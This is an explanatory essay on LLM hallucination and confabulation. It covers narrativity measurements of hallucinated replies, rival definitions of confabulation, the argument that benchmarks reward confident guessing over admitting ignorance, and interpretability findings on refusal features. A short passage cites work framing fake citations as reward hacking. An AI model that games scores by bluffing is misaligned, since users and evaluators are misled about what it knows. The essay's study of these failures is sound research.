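# Whether language models confabulate in the form of stories, and what that says about human storytelling

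## What confabulation and narrativity mean

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently, such as citing a court case or a paper that doesn't exist. Most researchers call this hallucination. Some prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for when patients fill a gap in memory with a false account and believe it. In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) found that hallucinated replies scored higher than truthful ones on a measure of story-likeness, and argued that this mirrors a human habit of making sense of things by telling stories.

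The two main rival explanations are that models guess, because training and testing reward a plausible answer over an admission of ignorance, and that they continue the kind of story-like, human-written text they learned from. A model's mistakes might reveal something about why people tell stories if Sui and colleagues are right, but they probably reveal less if models only guess or imitate. Researchers use "confabulation" in at least four senses, so the dispute is hard to follow without defining some terms first.

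### How fluent text comes out false

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each token that could come next in a text, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The pick is often partly random. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, explain that the program may choose among the most likely tokens instead of always taking the top one, which imitates the variety of human writing. As a result, the same question can get different answers. The probabilities come from training. Developers run a very large amount of text through the model and adjust the model until it predicts the next token well, then use human feedback to steer it towards answers that people find useful.

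No step in this loop checks whether a sentence is true, and the model does the same calculation whether its answer is right or wrong. Much of the training text is true, so a likely continuation is often true as well. But the training text contains many sentences of the form "she was born in such-and-such a town" and may mention a particular minor politician's birthplace once or never. The model can then learn the form of the sentence with almost no information about the fact. Pantsar and Fabry similarly argue that mistakes are bound to happen where content fits badly with the general patterns.

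### Hallucination, faithfulness and factuality

Hallucination is model output that is false or unsupported but presented as true. The definition covers failures of faithfulness, where a source the model received doesn't support the reply, and failures of factuality, where the reply is false. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* makes the same distinction, between output that violates its instructions or source and output that contradicts verifiable knowledge.

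Suppose a model has to summarise a short article about the opening of the Golden Gate Bridge in May 1937. The summary correctly says that Joseph Strauss was the chief engineer, but the article never names him. That sentence is true but unfaithful to the article. If the article misprints the year as 1973 and the summary repeats it, that sentence is faithful but false. Sui and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Cao and others, which showed that some hallucinations in machine-written summaries are factual, like the sentence about Strauss, and can even improve the summary. So a collection of "hallucinated" replies may contain a fair number of true ones, and findings about it may concern unsupported text more than falsehood.

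According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), language researchers first used "hallucination" for failures of faithfulness and later extended it to failures of factuality. Kim and colleagues would narrow it again, to wrong answers that carry no expression of doubt. They argue that such answers give the reader no cue to check them, and that fluency alone is no use as a criterion because current models are nearly always fluent. Of the 91 papers they reviewed with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so.

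### The quarrel over the word

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" as the term for a chatbot's false statements. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience with no external stimulus. Chatbots have no sensory experiences, so Smith and colleagues object that the word wrongly suggests perception, and with it consciousness. A confabulation, which does not involve perception, is a mistaken reconstruction shaped by existing knowledge and context, and the person who produces it does not recognise the mistake. Smith and colleagues concede that "confabulation" is less familiar and less evocative.

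"Confabulation" is also not an accusation, since people who confabulate don't intend to deceive. By contrast, Emsley (2023), in *ChatGPT*, proposed "fabrications and falsifications", the terms that research-integrity codes use for misconduct. Emsley edits the journal *Schizophrenia*. Kim and colleagues, however, cite an earlier study in which 40.46% of researchers preferred "fabrication". Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, worried about stigma for people who really do hallucinate, and suggested "AI misinformation". Sui and colleagues also think "confabulation" is less stigmatizing. More importantly for their argument, they add that healthy people confabulate in everyday life, when they rebuild a memory or fill in the details of a story, so the word need not imply that anything has gone wrong.

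The philosophers Pantsar and Fabry reject both words. They have three objections to "confabulation". First, it has no settled meaning even among those who study it in people. Some use it for a fault of memory, others for a feature of speech or for badly supported belief, and they apply it both to dementia patients and to healthy volunteers in experiments on decision-making. Second, narrowing it to memory doesn't help, because confabulating a memory means seeming to remember an event from one's own past, and a chatbot has no such past. Third, people confabulate for a largely unconscious purpose, to make sense of events that matter to them, and Pantsar and Fabry see no evidence that any chatbot does this.

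The objection about memory rules out using "confabulation" literally, but hardly anyone does. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) accept nearly everything Pantsar and Fabry say about mechanism and still use the word. They see the likeness in observable behaviour, the filling of gaps and the drift towards coherence, and call the causes "fundamentally different". (They would reserve "hallucination" for speech-recognition programs, which sometimes transcribe words that nobody spoke when the audio is silent or noisy.) Someone who uses "confabulation" only to mean "plausible gap-filling" can ignore the objection about purpose, but Sui and colleagues can't, because they say model confabulation resembles sense-making.

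### Four definitions

As for the complaint that the word has no settled meaning, research on language models has since made matters worse.

Sui and colleagues quote a clinical definition of confabulation as a disorder in which a patient generates a false memory without meaning to deceive. Applied strictly, this definition covers nothing that chatbots do. Writers who borrow it for language models drop the requirement of a false memory, and say that a model confabulates when it lacks information and produces something plausible in its place. This excludes falsehoods that were in the training text. De Boer and colleagues say a model that repeats one is "simply misinformed."

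Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues define confabulation differently in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). They use the word for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices among tokens. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, although the instructions are identical. They exclude systematic failures of reasoning and answers that are consistently wrong because the training data were wrong. Their detector, semantic entropy, measures how much the meanings of repeated answers vary. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, from April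 2026, still uses the word this way, describing confabulated answers as arbitrary or mutually inconsistent across repeated runs.

Sui and colleagues define confabulation as "a latent narrative impulse to generate more substantive and coherent outputs". The impulse is to work the available information into a self-consistent story, even when there isn't enough of it, and the result in that case is fictional but plausible detail. Unlike the other definitions, this one names a tendency and treats falsehood as only a possible result. Read literally, it means that a true and well-told answer could express the impulse, while a wrong date in a bare sentence hardly would. In their measurements, though, Sui and colleagues count replies as confabulated if existing datasets label them as hallucinated, whatever their form.

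People also give false answers that are not stories. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) collected human confabulations by asking people questions they could not answer and having them answer anyway. One reply gave invented rules for a type of American retirement account, with a flat 15% tax on withdrawals and compulsory payouts from the age of 65. Another explained a command in the database language SQL incorrectly, but in the usual textbook order. Both are confabulations in the gap-filling sense, but they read like passages from a manual rather than stories.

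The most recent definition, from Kim and colleagues, is a test that starts with a question a model has answered wrongly. The tester rewords the question without changing its meaning or adding hints, and also varies the instructions and the settings that control how the model picks tokens. If any attempt produces the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion", meaning that the model had the knowledge but failed to apply it. If no attempt succeeds but at least one produces an admission of doubt, the result is classed as expressed uncertainty, not hallucination. The error is a confabulation only if every attempt produces a wrong answer with no hedge. The label therefore depends on how many variations are tried, since a further rewording can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. In practice, the labels stabilized after about ten rewordings.

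Kim and colleagues ran the test on two fairly small models with trivia and other short factual questions. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations in their sense and 62% were semantic illusions. When the instructions also invited the models to admit uncertainty, confabulations fell to 4%, expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%, and semantic illusions barely changed.

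This definition nearly reverses the one in *Nature*. Farquhar and colleagues treat a wrong answer about Sotorasib as a prime example of confabulation because the model may answer correctly on the next run. For the same reason, Kim and colleagues would call it a semantic illusion. If a model has absorbed a falsehood from its training text and repeats it however anyone phrases the question, Kim and colleagues call that a confabulation, while Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude it. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. Both definitions still apply when a model gives a different wrong answer every time and never the right one.

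| Output, given without any hedge | Clinical sense, by analogy | Farquhar and colleagues | Sui and colleagues, read literally | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on one run, right on the next | Doubtful, as the information is there | Yes | Only if it takes story form | No |
| The same wrong answer to every wording, learned from a false text | No | No | Only if it takes story form | Yes |
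| A new wrong answer each time, never the right one | Yes | Yes | Only if it takes story form | Yes |
| An invented anecdote in a reply about a real person | Yes | Only if it changes between runs | Yes | Only if no rewording brings out a correct reply |

Researchers can classify even the same stock example differently. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people tend to answer "two", though they know it was Noah. De Boer and colleagues list the question among those that lead models to confabulate, while Kim and colleagues use it to explain what a semantic illusion is. Evidence about confabulation in one sense therefore doesn't automatically apply to another, and readers have to check which errors the researchers counted in each case.

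### Narrativity

Narrativity is the degree to which a text is story-like. Scholars of narrative once classed texts as either stories or not. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) traces the move to a sliding scale back to work by Giora and Shen in 1994. The scale suits ordinary prose better because a news report or a chatbot's answer about a historical figure falls somewhere between a clear story, such as a novel, and a clear non-story, such as a tax table.

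Three dimensions make up the usual scale. They derive from the narrative theorist David Herman, and Piper, So and Bamman (2021), in *Narrative Theory for Computational Narrative Understanding*, helped to bring such theory into computing; So is also one of the authors of the storytelling paper. Agency is the prominence of distinct characters who experience events and respond to them, or in Herman's phrase "the lived, felt experience of human or human-like agents". Event sequencing is how clearly the text arranges happenings in time. World building is how far it creates a place that a reader can picture and feel. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) rates each from 1 to 5 and takes the average:

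Narrativity = (agency + event sequencing + world building) / 3

Human raters can apply such scales fairly consistently. In *ARGUS* (2026), a study of persuasion in argumentative texts, three annotators scored the same dimensions and typically differed by less than half a point.

A false claim can sit at either end of the scale. Here is one as a bare statement:

> Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in Paris in 1928.

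And here it is as a short story:

> In September 1928 Alexander Fleming returned from holiday to his laboratory in Paris. The room was stuffy, and dishes he had meant to wash stood piled on the bench. He picked one up, annoyed to find mould on it, and was about to put it aside when he noticed a clear ring where the bacteria had died. He carried the dish down the corridor to show a colleague.

Fleming discovered penicillin in London, so both versions are wrong on the same point. A rater might give the bare statement 2 for agency, because it names a person and says what he did but not what he experienced, and the story 5, because he is annoyed, notices something and changes his mind. For event sequencing, the statement might get 1, because it has a single dated event, and the story 4, because it has a return, a near miss, a discovery and a walk down the corridor, each leading to the next. The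 ratings for world building might also be 1 and 4, because "Paris" and "1928" are only labels, while a reader can picture the story's stuffy room and piled dishes. The averages are about 1.3 and 4.3. Changing "Paris" to "London" corrects the central claim in both versions without changing any rating. However, the story makes many more claims than the statement, and each of them could also be wrong.

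Sui and colleagues measured narrativity with a story classifier, a small model trained to distinguish stories from other text, rather than by averaging three ratings. The narrativity score is the classifier's probability output, between 0 and 1. Both methods measure a property of the text. But Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) point out in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* that "narrative" can mean a kind of text or a mode of human thought. The "impulse" in Sui and colleagues' definition belongs with the second meaning, while their scores directly measure only the first. A high score is equally consistent with a model that has something like a narrative impulse and with one that was trained on many stories.

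## The case that confabulation is storytelling

People who half remember an event usually join the fragments into an account in which one thing leads to another, adding a detail or two where needed. Sui and colleagues think language models do something similar, which is why they define confabulation as a "latent narrative impulse".

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why a lighthouse keeper left his post, and the chatbot has only a two-line record of his start in 1904 and departure in 1911. The chatbot might answer that the keeper's wife fell ill that winter and that he moved inland to be near a doctor. The record doesn't support this answer, but the answer fits the dates and gives the keeper a motive. A random error, such as a departure date of 1893, would not fit. Sui and colleagues hold that people fill gaps with the same kind of account, which need not be factual but has "close semantic verisimilitude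 to reality". They see the falsehood as a side effect of a habit that people depend on.

### Why people fill gaps with stories

Sui and colleagues begin their argument about people with linguistics. Readers and listeners assume by default that a text is coherent, and they look for a hidden connection when they can't see one. Most people who read "The keeper left in 1911. The winter had been hard." will assume that he left because of the winter, even though there is no stated cause. Stories are a good source of such connections because they link events to motives and consequences in familiar ways.

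Sui and colleagues find support in several other fields. Bruner, Fisher and Herman, the theorists they rely on most, treat storytelling as a basic way of organising experience. In early AI research, Schank and Abelson stored the expected sequence of events in common situations, so that a program could interpret a text that left most of them out. Given the usual sequence of a restaurant meal, a program can infer that a customer who left a tip had probably eaten. Sui and colleagues also cite clinical work in which patients recover better from traumatic events when they can fit those events into a coherent story about themselves.

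All of this supports the claim that stories help people, but it isn't evidence about language models. For evidence about models, Sui and colleagues needed to show that hallucinated text has more of a story's form than truthful text does.

### Scoring three sets of dialogues

They used a story classifier built from ELECTRA-large, a language model that classifies text rather than writing it. They trained it further on Reddit posts that experts had labelled as stories or non-stories.

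They trained several such models, which performed about equally well, with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.85 on the Reddit test posts and 0.81 to 0.84 on a larger collection from other researchers. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen story higher than a randomly chosen non-story, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Sui and colleagues picked ELECTRA-large because, when they read through its classifications, it seemed to carry over best to dialogue. They checked its output on the dialogues by hand but give no accuracy figure. The missing figure matters because a chatbot's reply of a sentence or two doesn't look much like a Reddit post.

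They applied the classifier to three benchmarks, which are standard datasets for testing models. Each contains conversations between a user and a chatbot, with labels showing which replies are hallucinated. FaithDial has 21,445 original replies, BEGIN has 2,397 and the dialogue part of HaluEval has 20,000. People wrote the original FaithDial replies, ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated ones in HaluEval, and BEGIN mixes human and model writing. For FaithDial and BEGIN, "truthful" means only that the annotators didn't label any part of the reply as hallucinated.

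| Benchmark | Hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.612 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | no such label | 0.638 |

Hallucinated replies have the highest average narrativity in every row. The gap is about half a standard deviation on FaithDial and BEGIN, but only about a tenth on HaluEval. Where there is a middle category, its average also falls in the middle, as one would expect if story form and unsupported content rise together.

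Annotators had rewritten FaithDial's hallucinated replies to agree with the source material, so each original can also be compared with a corrected version from the same point in the same conversation. The originals were generally more story-like. This is better evidence than the comparison of averages because differences of topic can't explain it. It still doesn't identify a cause, since deleting an unsupported anecdote usually makes a reply less story-like, whatever led the writer to include it.

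Sui and colleagues next asked how well narrativity predicts the hallucination label. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a number, and counted partly hallucinated replies as hallucinated. With their estimates filled in, the formula is:

P(hallucinated) = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.368 + 0.631 × narrativity))

The coefficient of 0.631 is more than ten times its standard error of 0.059, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the regression doesn't separate truthful from hallucinated replies very well. If narrativity rises from 0.5 to 0.6, about the gap between the two on FaithDial, the predicted probability of hallucination rises from about 66% to 68%. Sui and colleagues suspect they have underestimated the association, because partly hallucinated replies score slightly lower than fully hallucinated ones. They describe the regression as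 covering FaithDial and BEGIN, but its 43,842 observations match the total for all three benchmarks. If HaluEval was included, the very small gap in its 20,000 replies will also have lowered the coefficient.

### Coherence

Sui and colleagues argue that coherence is much of what makes stories useful, so they scored the coherence of the dialogues with DEAM, a model that other researchers had trained to recognise conversations whose meaning had been deliberately scrambled. They then used beta regression, a method for outcomes between 0 and 1, to test whether more story-like replies were also more coherent.

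More narrative replies tended to be more coherent, with a coefficient of 0.372 and a standard error of 0.029. But in a sample of 65,287 observations, even a faint pattern is statistically significant. The pseudo R-squared, a rough measure of how much of the variation a statistical model accounts for, was 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Narrativity is therefore almost useless for predicting how coherent a particular reply will be. With the method's standard link function, a rise in narrativity from 0.5 to 0.6 goes with a rise in expected coherence of less than 0.01.

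Sui and colleagues say they "must refrain from asserting that narrativity drives coherence", though they think the research on human storytelling makes it likely. Their abstract is less careful in describing hallucinated replies as more coherent than truthful ones, because the regression they report relates coherence to narrativity and leaves out the hallucination label. Hallucinated replies are somewhat more story-like, and story-like replies are very slightly more coherent, but these two weak correlations don't imply that hallucinated replies are more coherent.

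### From story form to value

The title of the paper promises a "surprising value" in hallucinations. The argument for it is roughly this:

1. People use stories to make sense of partial information, and they benefit from doing so.
2. Confabulated text shares that form. It is more story-like than truthful text, and story-like text tends to be more coherent.
3. Therefore, removing confabulation from language models may remove something useful.

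Sui and colleagues draw a modest conclusion. They accept that hallucinations do harm in law, medicine and other fields where truth matters, but they object to treating every hallucination as a defect to eliminate. Even this requires the further assumption that text in the form of a story has whatever is good about human storytelling when a model produces it. The paper contains two ways this could be true.

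The confabulated text may itself help the reader. An answer about a sick wife and a move inland is easier to follow and remember than a statement that the record contains no reason. But a user who wanted to know why the keeper left now has a false belief, which is worse than not knowing. Experiments would have to show whether readers gain anything that outweighs this harm. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no human readers, and planned experiments to find out whether people get more from story-like confabulations than from plainer factual replies.

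The other possibility is that the text is worthless but the ability that produces it is valuable. Sui and colleagues warn that dismissing confabulation "would risk eliminating critical behavioral and cognitive capacities central to communication and sense-making". On this view, if developers train models never to fill a gap, the models may get worse at explaining, connecting and imagining. I think this is the better version of the argument because it doesn't require anybody to benefit from a falsehood.

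The claim that confabulation is storytelling requires the falsehoods and the storytelling to depend on the same mechanisms inside the model. If they don't, a developer could teach a chatbot to admit that the record doesn't include the keeper's reasons without making it any worse at writing a novel about him on request. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* tests this, with mixed results, by switching off a model's story-related parts and checking whether it then favours falsehoods less.

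Sui and colleagues also cite theoretical work from 2023 and 2024 on whether developers could eliminate hallucination, some of which concludes that a certain amount is statistically inevitable. That may be a reason to tolerate hallucinations, but it doesn't show that they are useful. Other papers they cite describe a trade-off between accuracy and creativity, which supports their case better, because each gain in accuracy would then make a model less inventive.

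Their examples of useful hallucination include designing new proteins, suggesting ideas to creative writers and finding new legal analogies. Suggesting ideas to writers fits the storytelling view well, but designing proteins doesn't, because a protein has no characters or plot and its value can't come from narrativity. At most, the protein example shows that departing from known facts is sometimes productive.

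### Filling gaps in an archive

*Critical Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, proposes that confabulation could help fill gaps in historical archives. The idea comes from Saidiya Hartman, a scholar of the history of slavery. Archives contain very little about most enslaved people, and what they do contain comes largely from those who held power over them. Hartman's method, "critical fabulation", uses storytelling to imagine what might have happened in the gaps, while staying close to the surviving evidence and not presenting speculation as fact. The method takes a great deal of close reading, so Sui and colleagues asked whether language models could help by proposing candidates for a missing event.

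They tested this with timelines of little-documented people's lives, in which each event had a one-sentence description. They hid one event from each timeline, told the model roughly when it had happened, and asked for the missing sentence. In half of the conditions, they also told the model what type of event it was.

A model that had read about these people in training could answer from memory, which would ruin the test. To prevent this, Sui and colleagues drew on the Black Writing and Thought Collection, an archive of 20,686 documents from the early 1700s onwards, some of them never widely distributed. They searched the entire public training data of OLMo-2, a family of open models, for every sentence in the archive, and discarded the 21% of documents with a hundred or more matches. From the rest they chose people whose names were also rare in the training data, then removed those with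 only passing mentions, which left 156. OpenAI's o3 model compiled the timelines, which had a median of six events. Annotators checked 30 of the timelines and judged 98.3% of the event descriptions correct, though only two-thirds of the timelines included the person's most significant events.

The results table covers 18 models. The best score was 59.7%, from OpenAI's GPT-5-chat, with the event type supplied and a prompt that encouraged creative answers. Most models stayed below 50%. Much newer models now exist and may do better, so the ranking of event types is probably more informative than the top score:

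| Type of event | What it covers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Jobs, titles and appointments | 44.8% |
| Relational | Ties to other people and groups | 41.4% |
| Agentive | Things the person did | 37.8% |
| Observational | Things the person saw or recorded | 36.2% |
| Cognitive | Beliefs, attitudes and changes of mind | 24.9% |

These percentages measure similarity in gist, not historical accuracy. A program converted the model's sentence and the recorded event into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and counted the answer as correct if the two were similar enough. Sui and colleagues set the cutoff to agree as well as possible with one annotator, who had judged whether pairs of events matched in gist. They had told the annotator to accept small differences of detail and to ignore real-world accuracy, so a "correct" answer may have the wrong employer or the wrong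 town. The scoring can also be too harsh. The annotator complained that a yes-or-no label penalised answers that were right except for one critical detail.

Subject to those limits, the experiment shows that models given a handful of surrounding events can often propose something close to what happened, with little chance of having memorised the answer. A historian with thousands of fragmentary records might well find this useful. But Sui and colleagues scored only models, so we don't know how a historian would do on the same timelines.

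It is harder to call this ability storytelling. Narrativity depends heavily on agents who experience things, and the models were worst at events that concern what a person thought or felt. They were best at jobs and titles, which are the least story-like part of a life and often follow a predictable pattern. Sui and colleagues suggest that inner states are hard because the surrounding events don't determine them. That is plausible, and it would probably make them hard for people too. But a good guesser with no narrative impulse would also do best on jobs and titles and worst on inner states.

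The seven prompts that Sui and colleagues tried give a more direct test. One told the model to confabulate, in the sense of their 2024 definition. If models fill gaps well because of a narrative impulse, encouraging that impulse should help. Compared with the plain instructions, this prompt raised the scores of ten models and lowered those of eight. When the models were also given the type of event, it raised nine and lowered nine. Another prompt, taken from HaluEval, asked for an answer that sounds plausible but is factually incorrect. Without the event type, it lowered the scores of all 18 models, and GPT-4o fell from 42.6% to 17.2%. That is hardly surprising, since the prompt asked for wrong answers, but it does mean that plausible invention helps only when it aims at the truth. Some of the other prompts for creative answers did better. Sui and colleagues conclude that steering models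 towards hallucination reliably improves performance, which seems too strong for such uneven results.

The task also may not involve hallucination at all, because nobody presents the output as true. The researchers mark the gap and instruct the model to fill it, and anyone using the answer knows it is a conjecture. The lighthouse answer would be harmless too if the chatbot offered the sick wife as one of several possible reasons. *Critical Confabulation* is therefore good evidence that filling gaps can be useful when everyone knows it is happening, but much weaker evidence for the value of the unannounced falsehoods in the 2024 benchmarks, which are what most people want to get rid of.

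### Value without stories

Other researchers have defended hallucination for reasons that have little to do with narrative. *Valuable Hallucinations* (2025) places Sui and colleagues in a small but growing literature that defends hallucination, along with a study by Yuan and Färber in which hallucinations improved language models' performance on drug-discovery tasks. In *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (2025), Yang and colleagues built a benchmark for what they call intelligent hallucinations, which they regard as a catalyst for creativity.

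*Position: Reframing Hallucination* (2026) argues that developers who minimise every departure from established knowledge also suppress the exploration that innovation needs. It distinguishes hallucinations that are merely inconsistent with the facts from those that are new. In *Crossing the Chasm from LLM Hallucinations to Invention via Abduction*, Galitsky (2026) proposes keeping hallucinations and using structured reasoning to identify the flawed ones and repair some of them. Galitsky reports that this produced more inventions that were feasible and non-trivial.

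These arguments reach the same conclusion as the storytelling view without relying on its main premise. An unexpected chemical hypothesis can be valuable if it turns out to be right, whether or not anyone could tell it as a story. If these arguments are correct, eliminating hallucination might remove something valuable, but measurements of narrativity would not help identify it.

They also depend on how often an invention is any good. If only one in 20 had potential, for instance, someone would have to go through about 20 inventions to find one, and then check whether it was true.

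## The case that story form is a by-product of guessing and imitation

The chatbot may have given the lighthouse keeper a sick wife without any narrative impulse. It had to continue a sentence about why a man left his post, and illness in the family is a likely reason. The guessing and imitation accounts are compatible, because the first explains why the model produced an answer instead of "I don't know" and the second explains why the answer took the form of a small story.

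### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the guessing account in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Their explanation starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They prove that a model would make errors even if every sentence in its training text were true. The proof compares writing statements with judging them. Suppose someone mixes true statements with an equal number of random but plausible errors, and a judge has to sort them. A language model can act as the judge, because it gives every statement a probability. Statements above a certain cutoff count as true and the rest as errors. The cutoff is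 1/E, where E is the number of plausible wrong answers. Then:

Error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid answers. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the difference between the share of the model's output above the cutoff and the share of the training text above it.

If a birthday never appears in the training text, the model can do no better than give all 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. This is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so as a judge the model rejects every date, including the right one, and misjudges half of the mixture. With δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate in writing of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is also how often a blind guess at a birthday is wrong. Spelling is easy to judge because it follows patterns that a model can learn from many examples, so the formula gives a very low minimum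 error rate for it.

A model could avoid all errors by replying "I don't know" to everything, but its output would be nothing like its training text, and δ would be large. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because this kind of mismatch makes a model worse at predicting text. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a newly pretrained model to hallucinate, but they don't think the hallucinations have to persist after later training.

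Counting the facts that appear exactly once in a model's training text gives an estimate of how many facts the model is missing. The method goes back to Alan Turing. A naturalist who has seen many species only once can expect to find many more that she hasn't seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts some corrections, which come to just under five percentage points with ten million training examples and perfect calibration. That leaves a minimum error rate of about 15%. A matching theorem shows that a well-designed algorithm could keep errors to about 20.4% in the same case, so the estimate is fairly tight. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that in simulations by Miao and Kearns, hallucination also rose and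 fell with the novelty of the training data as the theory predicts.

The proof applies equally to dates and anecdotes. It builds on an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, in which hallucination doesn't depend on whether a statement is true in the ordinary sense. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates in that framework if it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia. The theory therefore best explains unsupported details, some of which may be true.

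The explanation based on one-off facts is weaker for invented references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of their paper, published in *Nature*. They point out that most publications appear many times online, in places such as CVs and journal references, so few should be one-off facts, yet models have often invented references. They suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. This is plausible, but the calculation about one-off facts doesn't predict it. Missing facts also can't explain the errors that Kim and colleagues call semantic illusions, where some change of wording or settings brings out the right answer.

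### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing correctly. Over 100 such questions, it can expect 20 points if it always guesses and none if it always says "I don't know". To make honesty pay, the test has to take points away for errors. If p is the chance of being right and L is the number of points lost for an error, then:

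Expected score of a guess = p − (1 − p) × L

| Points lost for an error | Expected score of a 20% guess | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 9 | −7.0 | 0 |

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points, and "I don't know" earns zero, the model should guess only when its chance of being right is greater than L/(1 + L). With no penalty for wrong answers, any chance above zero is enough. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

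OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the research, compares two models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned a point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

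The *Nature* paper tested a simple remedy on four leading models of the time. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's average scores on 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a one-point penalty for errors.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right after the check | Wrong after the check |
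|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The check reduced errors in every model, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. Claude Opus 4.5 came last on accuracy even though it made fewer errors than GPT-5 or Grok 4. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

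Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state the penalty for errors in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. Stating a penalty of one point helped somewhat, raising GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18. But when the penalty was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, and would have done better to decline every question. So the models' errors can't all come from rational guessing under the rules, and some came from overconfidence.

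*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, inability to retrieve a fact and a reward for answering anyway, but do not separate them experimentally. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but an honest reply would be different for each.

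*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) goes further and argues that better scoring can't solve the problem. On this view, a model has no mechanism for detecting that it lacks information, and coherence drives its output wherever information is thin. Admitting ignorance is then just another pattern of words it has learned to produce in certain contexts. If this were right, the guessing account would be closer to the storytelling view, because coherence would mostly determine what the model makes up. But research on the internal workings of models has found signals that track missing information.

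### When a name seems familiar

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found directions in models' internal activity that indicate whether the model recognises a person or thing as one it can recall facts about. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, then traced how such signals affect answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. They worked with features, patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept.

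The researchers asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays. Claude didn't know the name, so it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. This reply came from a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. When Claude was asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and it replied "Basketball". The researchers then artificially switched on the known-answer features while asking about Batkin, and Claude named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

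The same thing can happen without any interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Several of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. It seems Karpathy's name was familiar enough to turn off the default refusal, although the model couldn't reliably recall any of his papers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, says the model then "proceeds to confabulate", meaning it gives a plausible but untrue answer.

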